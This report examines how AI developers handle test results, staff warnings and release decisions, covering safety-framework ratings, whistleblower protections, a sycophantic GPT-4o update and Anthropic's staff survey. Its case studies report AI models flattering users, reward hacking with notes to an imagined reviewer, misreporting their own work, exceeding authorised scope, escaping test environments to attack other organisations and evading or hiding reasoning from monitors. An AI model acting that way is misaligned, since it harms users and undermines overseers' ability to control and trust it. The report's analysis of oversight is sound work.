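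Fewer than 3% of the people emailed responded, so these percentages are a poor guide to Microsoft as a whole. The researchers couldn't identify who worked on language models, so they emailed far more people than they needed. The response rate among people who did that work was probably higher, but nobody knows by how much. People frustrated with their tests may also have been more likely to respond.

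### Testers who have to sell their work

Ten of the 19 people in van der Maden and colleagues' study said they had to campaign inside their companies for time and money to do testing. The governance specialist called her job "95% communication". A designer of voice systems for cars said that a young project has to compete with other ideas inside the company, and that user tests matter only to the extent that they help it win. He saw this as a way to fund better user studies later, which is understandable. But a tester whose project depends on a good result has much the same conflict of interest as a developer that publishes its own scores, and the tester's results may mislead senior managers.

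The need to persuade can also affect the choice of measure. The team with the groundedness score chose it partly because product managers understood it and partly because colleagues objected to it least. Another team combined its results into a single number because managers found separate figures confusing. Neither choice was dishonest, but a single number can hide a serious weakness when the other results are strong.

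In an earlier study summarised by van der Maden and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 61 people, mostly academics, who tested text-generating software before the boom in large language models. 77% tested mainly to report results in papers rather than to decide whether to deploy a system, and 54% favoured using as many metrics as possible. Using many metrics becomes best-of-N selection if researchers publish only the best few scores.

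*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that safety teams at the largest developers face similar pressure to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early so that a model can ship on time. This is plausible, but the paper makes the claim as part of a case for independent auditing, cites only one example, and didn't survey the teams.

### Nobody has measured how common these practices are

Interviews can show that something happens, but not how often. Psychologists have surveyed their own field to find out. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) cites a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% admitted to thinking up a hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as if it had come first. Bell and Kampman remarked that researchers could easily run the same survey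 in machine learning, but five years later no one seems to have published one.

The closest evidence comes from a questionnaire. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) asked 47 volunteers from AI, physics and medicine to describe up to three kinds of misconduct or questionable practice that they had observed, encountered or suspected were common in their field. The study condensed the answers into 18 behaviours and built a test of AI research assistants around them. The questionnaire was a good way to collect examples, but it can't show how often they happen, because someone who sees results dropped every week and someone who only suspects that it happens could give the same answer.

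The psychologists' figures are a poor substitute for data on AI developers' staff. A psychologist who admits to selective reporting may have done it once in a long career, and academic psychologists need publishable findings in a way that a company's testers don't. Researchers surveying AI developers' staff would have to ask how many of their recent projects involved each practice, and persuade them that their employers would never see the answers.

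### Reporting lines and rewards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the policies for managing catastrophic risks from AI, known as safety frameworks, of the 12 companies that had published them. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. Ten of the 12 scored at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but all 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. So most of these companies have explained how they decide but left it unclear what would lead them to say no, like the team that couldn't say what it would do about a groundedness score of 0.5.

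The frameworks are also weak on independent scrutiny inside the company. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Eight scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic scored above 25%. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group but 50% for the ability to challenge management, because its leaders can make decisions without the group. If the frameworks describe the companies accurately, a tester with an unwelcome result usually has to report it to the managers who want to launch the model.

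SaferAI, which produced the ratings, based its criteria on a risk management scheme that one of the paper's authors had helped to write, so a company could score badly for managing risk differently. A rating of a document also can't show whether anyone follows it, and the company's safeguards may be better or worse than the document describes.

Pay could matter as much as reporting lines, but neither group of interviewers listed it among their topics. Staff who own shares in a developer gain if a successful launch raises its value, and a bonus for launching on time rewards them more directly. That bonus pays out before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. Shares that employees must keep for years would lose value if the model later caused a disaster, so they probably give employees some reason to report a grave danger now. They do little to discourage employees from reporting a flattering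 coding score, which is unlikely to cause a disaster. Without evidence on how developers pay their testers, it's hard to say how much any of this matters.

### Ways to speak up, and the risks of doing so

An employee who thinks managers have suppressed a result can complain internally or go to someone outside the company. Stelling and colleagues also rated the 12 frameworks on "speak-up culture", which in practice meant rating what the documents promise to people who raise concerns.

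| Company | Score | What its framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a way to reach the board if the complaint is about that officer |
| G42, an Emirati company | 90% | Defined channels, anonymous reports and a prompt response |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing channels for concerns, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
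| xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblowing policy, but no commitment in the framework against retaliation |

The paper states that eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower, but if OpenAI scored 25%, the number is at most seven. That is still more than half of the companies if the other scores are correct. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy quoted in the ratings, and the July 2026 version still lets staff report breaches anonymously.

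These channels are mainly for reporting breaches of a company's safety policy. They may not help a tester who thinks colleagues stopped looking for a dangerous ability too soon, because a policy that leaves the amount of testing to staff's judgment is hard to breach. A promise of anonymity also offers less protection on a small team, because if only four people saw the result, their manager can probably guess who complained.

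Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest that staff may tell an independent reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. They also warn that staff may censor themselves in such interviews. They support the first prediction with a 2005 study of how people communicate with their superiors, which wasn't about AI companies. The reviewer must also be free to pass on what staff disclose, but all 12 frameworks scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

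Confidentiality agreements make it riskier to speak to outsiders. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but a broad agreement can also frighten people who want to report a danger. Some contracts also forbid "disparagement", which can include criticism that reveals no secrets. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues rated promised not to impose such terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. They found no similar promise at any other company.

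California's SB 53 overrides some of these agreements. It bars developers from punishing or contractually silencing certain employees who tell the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include people who test for weapons or hacking abilities, but probably not an engineer who notices that a colleague has inflated a coding score.

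Congress has been slower. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15 of that year, and the Senate referred it to a committee, where it remained on June 5, 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would protect workers who take warnings about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own bosses. Those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and double their lost pay.

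*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the act. It claims that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements deter employees from talking to the federal government, but describes AI companies' use of such agreements as "alleged". A House discussion draft dated June 2, 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle that includes whistleblower protections.

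### Why a better team may report more errors

If a company made it safer to speak up, its testers would probably report more problems, and an executive who compared teams by how many they reported would think things had got worse. This difficulty arose in a study of hospitals thirty years ago.

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer medication errors. She studied eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed the units' nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 of 289 replied.

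The units that rated their nurse managers more highly had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). Edmondson argued that the recorded rate depends on how willing people are to report errors as well as how many they make. In one strict unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the most open unit, the manager thought it essential not to punish people for mistakes.

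Two other pieces of evidence support her explanation. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the survey, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking matched the error rates closely, except for one unit. Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. Errors known only because staff volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with good coaching by the nurse manager, compared with 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts. If the better-led units had been more careless, the second correlation should have been higher.

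Eight units is a very small sample, though. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95, and the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Two more direct measures, a score for willingness to report and a question about whether the unit holds mistakes against people, gave results in the same direction but weren't statistically significant. Edmondson says that her data can't separate the errors people made from the errors they reported, and that the better-led units may or may not have been safer.

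Nurses were reporting their own mistakes or those of close colleagues, while an AI tester usually reports a fault in a model that other people built. Testers therefore have less reason to be ashamed and more reason to fear a quarrel with whoever wants to launch. But in both cases, a low count of reported problems can reflect less reporting rather than fewer problems. Suppose one team's model has 20 serious faults and the team reports 18, while another team's model has 30 and the team reports 12. An executive who sees only the reports will think the second model is safer and may reward the less candid team. Readers who compare two developers' system cards can make the same mistake.

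A long list of faults doesn't prove that a team is honest either, since the model may simply be bad. The company can learn more by having someone independent examine a random sample of each team's test runs. If the reviewer finds ten faults in each sample, and the first team had already reported nine of its ten but the second only four, then the first team reports about 90% of its faults and the second about 40%. Dividing the 18 faults the first team reported by 0.9, and the second team's 12 by 0.4, gives totals of 20 and 30. With samples this small the estimates would be rough, and they would be too low if the faults that a team hides are also harder for the reviewer to find.

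## Release decisions made after warnings or bad test results

An honest warning changes a release only if someone with the authority to stop the release listens. Journalists and the companies have revealed enough about five release decisions to compare what the evidence showed, who objected, what the company did and what happened next.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | Who objected | What the company did | What followed |
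|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety tests done in about a week | Some safety staff | Launched on schedule | A dispute about whether the testing was adequate |
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good test scores, and users who liked it | Some expert testers | Launched | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| Anthropic's training of Claude Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Signs that the model was cheating to earn rewards | Not known | Threw away three days of training | More faults in training, and a month-long freeze on changes |
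| OpenAI's testing of new models, before July 2026 | Too little monitoring, according to two employees | The same two employees | Carried on as before, according to them | Models broke out of test environments |
| OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception than in the previous model | OpenAI's researchers | Cancelled the release | An investigation into the cause |

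Four of the five decisions were OpenAI's, so differences between companies explain little of the contrast.

### A week of safety tests for GPT-4o

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks before the company launched GPT-4o that May. OpenAI had compressed the tests into one week. According to Futurism, which summarised the report, one anonymous source said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

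OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and conceded only that the launch had been stressful for employees. An anonymous member of the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, said that dry runs had left enough time to complete the tests, but that the schedule was too tight and the team didn't want to repeat it.

These accounts are compatible. A team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate a strange result or try harder to elicit the model's capabilities. A low danger score from a hurried test looks the same in a system card as one from a thorough test. But nobody in Futurism's summary alleges that OpenAI ignored a bad test result. The party is also weak evidence, since companies plan launches in advance and can cancel them.

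### How good scores outweighed a correct warning

OpenAI itself gave a much fuller account of a later mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A week before publishing it, on April 24 and 25, 2025, the company had rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to please users even when that was bad for them. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

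The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's fixed tests of the model's abilities and behaviour mostly came out well before the launch. So did an A/B test, which tracked ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody flagged sycophancy by name. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff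 had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and researchers at the company were studying related problems.

OpenAI had good numbers for the model and a vague complaint about it. It launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

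OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to seek approval by flattering users was likely to pass. The results looked like strong evidence because several measures agreed, but they could easily have been just as good for a model with this fault. A result that is equally likely whether or not a fault exists is not evidence about that fault.

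Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 updates are badly sycophantic, and that these do as well in A/B tests as the sound ones. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 6 of the 10 sycophantic updates and 18 of the 90 sound ones. When testers are uneasy, the chance that an update is sycophantic rises from 10% to 25%, and a good A/B result doesn't change that. The testers' unease is still a false alarm three times out of four, so a manager can reasonably doubt it. But launching immediately makes sense only if the harm from a sycophantic update is less than three times the benefit of releasing a sound one without delay.

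A test for sycophancy would have given the manager stronger evidence. If the test caught 80% of sycophantic updates and wrongly failed 10% of sound ones, and its errors were independent of the testers', a fail would raise the chance that the update was sycophantic from 25% to 73%, and a pass would lower it to 7%. A pass would have given OpenAI much better grounds for launching. Without the test, OpenAI had only the testers' hunch about sycophancy, and it based its decision on an A/B result that couldn't show whether the update was sycophantic.

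OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days while the uneasy testers worked out what was bothering them and wrote prompts to measure it, but it describes its choice as one between launching and withholding the update. The update was routine, so a short delay would have done little harm.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was staff judgment and the A/B results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to publish known limitations with small updates as well as large ones. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance and admitted that its release notes had contained too little about the changes.

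OpenAI's admission that its decision was "the wrong call" makes its account more believable than a complete denial would be, but the company still chose which facts to include. It doesn't mention how many testers were uneasy, or whether testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't tell how much the warning stood out at the time. It blames gaps in its tests and how it interpreted the results, and doesn't discuss whether competition or a deadline influenced the decision.

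Anthropic's testing had a similar gap in 2026, involving a more serious fault. Some of its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during external security tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing hadn't warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a faulty hacking puzzle that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. Like OpenAI's sycophancy tests, these should catch a repeat of a known failure but offer less protection against one nobody has thought of.

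### Two employees and the monitoring of tests

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, which saw messages between staff and executives, reported this on September 29 in a story republished by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI introduced no extra security measures. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

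According to the Times, executives replied to the two employees and turned them down, though the paper describes this as ignoring them. A better reporting channel can keep warnings from getting lost, but here the executives received the warning and put the schedule first.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but also recognises "a need to move faster". He doesn't dispute the emails in the remarks the Times printed. The Times has a conflict of interest because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses in the story. But it had documents as well as anonymous sources, so its account is better supported than the complaints about GPT-4o in 2024.

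Part of the employees' complaint also fits what OpenAI wrote in August. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on training runs for its most advanced models, because it considered those the riskiest. This means it monitored testing less closely. It also partly excuses the executives, since a company with limited monitoring has to choose where to use it.

More monitoring might have helped. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models breached Hugging Face. The replay is a favourable test, because OpenAI built the system after the incident, and the employees would presumably have had an earlier,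 cruder version. An incident in September provides better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, the Times reports that a retrospective review found other unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed.

The employees were probably right that OpenAI should have monitored its tests more closely. But the published accounts don't show that the employees foresaw anything like the July attack, so it would be unfair to judge the executives as if they had been warned of it.

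Better monitoring was also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. Unlike the executives who answered the emails, who had put the schedule first, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that teams would have to wait as long as it took to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

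Under one of the new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Someone then has to show that it's safe to continue, whereas in April 2025 and in the email exchange, people with an unproven worry had to persuade someone to stop. The rule covers only alarms from the monitoring system, so it doesn't help an employee who has a bad feeling about a model.

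Outsiders who could demonstrate a problem got a better response than the employees. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, at first called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. An employee who warns that nobody is watching the tests can't point to a break-in until one has happened, and by then it is too late for the warning to prevent it.

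### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It made the decision because researchers had raised concerns during internal testing and the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The model was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at "scope authorization": it continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

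The model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and it was less likely to give up too early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy. A model that keeps going when it meets obstacles gets more done but also oversteps its instructions more often. Because the model was more useful but had worse alignment results, OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with the alignment tests. Even so, the results were reported, and OpenAI stopped the launch because of them.

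Since April 2025, OpenAI had gained tests that measured the fault, and executives could judge the new model by direct comparison with the previous one. After the sycophancy episode, the company had also promised that deception could block a launch. But the public mood had changed too. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joined calls for the industry to slow down. Only the week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after another model got round its restrictions. Releasing a model known to be more deceptive that week would have been reckless for public relations reasons alone. The decision is therefore consistent with OpenAI having learned to listen to its testers, but also with fear of bad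 headlines.

The decision still hurt OpenAI commercially, because OpenAI has often used the conference to launch products for software developers, and it competes with Anthropic for them. But customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI was giving up only an improvement.

In the interview, Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet" OpenAI's standard, but the Journal doesn't report any scores or what the standard was. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results.

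The Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while NPR called it a delay. Both descriptions have some basis. OpenAI dropped the launch of that version but planned to keep refining the underlying model while it investigated the regression, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Anthropic's earlier decision not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available also worked more as a delay than a permanent restriction. About two months later, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class that was more capable than any it had previously offered to the public. Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company was "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

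### Stopping earlier, during training

When a company finds a fault during training, it has no launch date to meet and no customers waiting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case from February 2026. Staff noticed that Mythos Preview was reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing the assigned task. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It also loaded its answers with disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

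Three days is a short delay, which makes this an easy case. The next decision was more disruptive. By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to them for roughly a month while it rebuilt the whole system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as faulty and returned them to use only after repairing them.

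Anthropic used automated monitors to flag suspicious training tasks, and a person then decided whether each flag was justified. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Reviewing only flagged tasks encourages this mistake. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Checking a sample of unflagged tasks as well would show how many faults the monitors miss.

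To find out what might have happened without these checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get round safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment makes it likely that the flagged problems were dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how much harm the freeze prevented, because Anthropic chose all 80 tasks for being exploitable, whereas most of the tasks in its normal training had passed its checks. Anthropic only "suspects" that its work prevented worse incidents, and it thinks the faults it missed may have contributed to the ones that happened.

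OpenAI has since moved some of its decisions to earlier stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, and it acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases. If a model fails early, staff have time to repair it before anyone has announced it. Higher-level oversight is looser, because OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

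OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) on a frontier model. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. The guidelines also recommend setting thresholds that block further work and keeping records of AI agents' actions in tamper-proof storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An investigator could then check a company's account of an incident against the original logs.

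### Staff concerns in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models more powerful than anything on sale. Daily Sabah summarises the report, which cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. The employees worried mainly that training teaches models to cheat for rewards, and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

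Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that they considered executives out of touch with how severe the risks had become. In response, OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow or hold back releases even when doing so was costly. It had also delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

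Two dozen people are too few to represent two companies with thousands of employees, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. A public letter gives a better idea of how widespread the concern was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of four developers had signed the letter, which called on the American government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. But the letter doesn't support the charge against executives, since Anthropic's chief executive signed it and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

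Because staff disagree, it is also hard to say what listening to them would mean. An executive who keeps training while tightening safeguards has followed one group's advice and rejected the other's. If something later goes wrong, the second group can truthfully say that the company overruled its warning.

Unlike the earlier cases, these warnings became public before anyone knew the outcome. Hindsight could not have shaped them, which should make them useful later, but only if they were specific enough to be right or wrong. A prediction that a named model would evade its monitors on a certain share of test runs would be much easier to check than a claim that a model is "too powerful to release."

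### The warnings that nobody hears about

In the cases where a company stopped, staff could show that the model had misled users in tests or written notes to an imaginary reviewer. Where OpenAI went ahead in 2025 and 2026, the objectors had an impression or a complaint about procedure. This suggests that companies are more likely to act on warnings tied to specific behaviour. But there are only five cases, and OpenAI's one decision to stop came after the disasters of the summer, when it would probably have taken any warning more seriously.

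Hindsight also makes old warnings seem clearer than they were. People now retell the testers' comment "slightly off" as a warning about sycophancy, and OpenAI now says that the testers' impressions were "hinting at something important". Testers may well have had the same impression of models that caused no trouble, but developers rarely write post-mortems about those models.

The larger difficulty is that most warnings never become public. Suppose staff at a company raise 100 objections to launches over several years, and 20 of them are correct.

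| | 20 correct warnings | 80 mistaken warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Executives acted on them | 15 problems avoided | 40 needless delays |
| Executives overruled them | 5 public failures | 40 ordinary launches |

Executives acted on three-quarters of the correct warnings, but reporters will hear about the five failures and perhaps little else, so it will look as if executives ignore everyone who turns out to be right. From outside, the company would look the same as one that had five failures because it received only five correct warnings and ignored them all. It would also look the same as one that avoided many more problems by delaying every launch at enormous cost.

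Companies choose which of their hidden successes to make public. Anthropic disclosed that it had thrown away three days of training in a post about incidents that had embarrassed it. OpenAI had good reason to publicise its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the industry was under pressure that week to look careful. Sources mostly tell journalists about warnings that a company overruled, while companies mostly publicise the ones they heeded, so combining the two kinds of story doesn't produce a fair sample.

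Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company could make its decisions easier to verify by recording every serious objection, what executives decided and why, in dated entries written before anyone knew the outcome. A reviewer could then count how often executives overruled staff who were right, and how often they delayed a model unnecessarily. OpenAI already recommends tamper-proof storage for records of its AI agents' actions, and it could store its employees' objections the same way.

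## Outside reviewers with inside access, and Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Companies keep most internal objections private, but they sometimes let outsiders read part of the record. In spring 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, five of whom initially gave answers that didn't support it. METR saw the survey questions and learned what happened to those five answers, so outsiders can trace them from the questionnaire to the sentence Anthropic published.

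### Why Anthropic relied on a survey

Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, reasoning that a model with a low score couldn't do the job. Opus 4.6 scored too high for most of these tests to rule it out. It made one program run 427 times faster, and a 300-fold speedup represented 40 hours of work by a human expert. On a set of small research projects it scored 0.613, just above the limit of 0.6, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February.

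High scores on these tests don't show that a model could do a research job, which includes week-long projects with vague goals. People who do that work are well placed to judge, so Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a better than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools).

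Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models. This time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It explained that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Both concerns are reasonable, but the change also made a lower estimate of the model's abilities more likely, which makes the results hard to compare with those of earlier surveys.

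Anthropic didn't decide in advance how many worrying answers would be too many. It expected a model past the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" from most or all parts of the company. It was unclear whether five out of 16 counted as many, so Anthropic had to interpret the number after seeing it. The product team that couldn't say what it would do about a groundedness score of 0.5 had the same problem.

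### How five answers became none

| Where the result appeared | What it said |
|---|---|
| First answers to the survey | 11 people thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, 3 thought it likely, and 2 thought it already possible |
| Detailed account in the system card | The 3 and the 2 had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection |
| Summary in the same system card | 0 of 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement within three months |
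| February Risk Report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |
| Anthropic's private explanation to METR | One of the five never directly answered the question when Anthropic followed up |

Anthropic had a good reason to question some of the five. Although they thought the model could replace a researcher, several also said that it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had made them only slightly more productive. Someone who gives such conflicting answers has probably misunderstood one of the questions.

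But Anthropic contacted all five, though only "several" had contradicted themselves, and it describes no follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom may have contradicted themselves too. Estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised people's productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the person who said 700% also thought a replacement unlikely. If so, Anthropic should have followed up with that person too. Rechecking only the alarming answers can lower their number but can't raise it, as in the earlier example of a 16-person survey.

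The result also lost detail each time Anthropic summarised it. The full account in the system card shows that five people first answered differently. The table in the Risk Report gives only the final result, so readers have to go to the system card to find the first answers. Neither the full account nor the table includes the person who never answered the follow-up question.

### What METR found when it saw the questions

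METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, rates each issue as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. METR found no critical issues.

| Problem with the survey or the account of it | METR's rating | Could a reader of the system card have found it? |
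|---|---|---|
| One of the five never directly answered the follow-up question | Significant | No |
| The most reassuring option covered every probability below 50% | Significant | Partly, because the card mentions the 50% line |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Yes |
| Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers | Minor | Yes |
| The title and framing may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | No |
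| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Yes |
| The survey asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, and the Risk Report dropped the word | Minor | No |

Anthropic told METR that the person who never gave a direct answer "was clearly answering something different" in the survey. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the person thought the model fell short. METR suggested reporting that one participant hadn't answered directly and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. The change from sixteen to fifteen matters because the missing person was one of the five who had given an alarming answer.

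METR seems to have rated these two problems the wrong way round. The missing answer affects one person's view, while the follow-up changed the reported result from five to none. METR rated the follow-up as minor partly because it had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five hard, though it saw only Anthropic's summaries of the exchanges. But one-sided checking lowers the count even when nobody applies pressure. METR did suggest that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic held these conversations by direct message, so the five had no anonymity.

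The coarse options are a bigger problem for the Risk Report than for the system card. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. That would accurately answer the system card's question, which used a 50% cutoff. But the Risk Report used the same answers to help show that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low". Its argument depended on the model lacking this ability, so a 40% chance would matter, even though a catastrophe would need much more to go wrong. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

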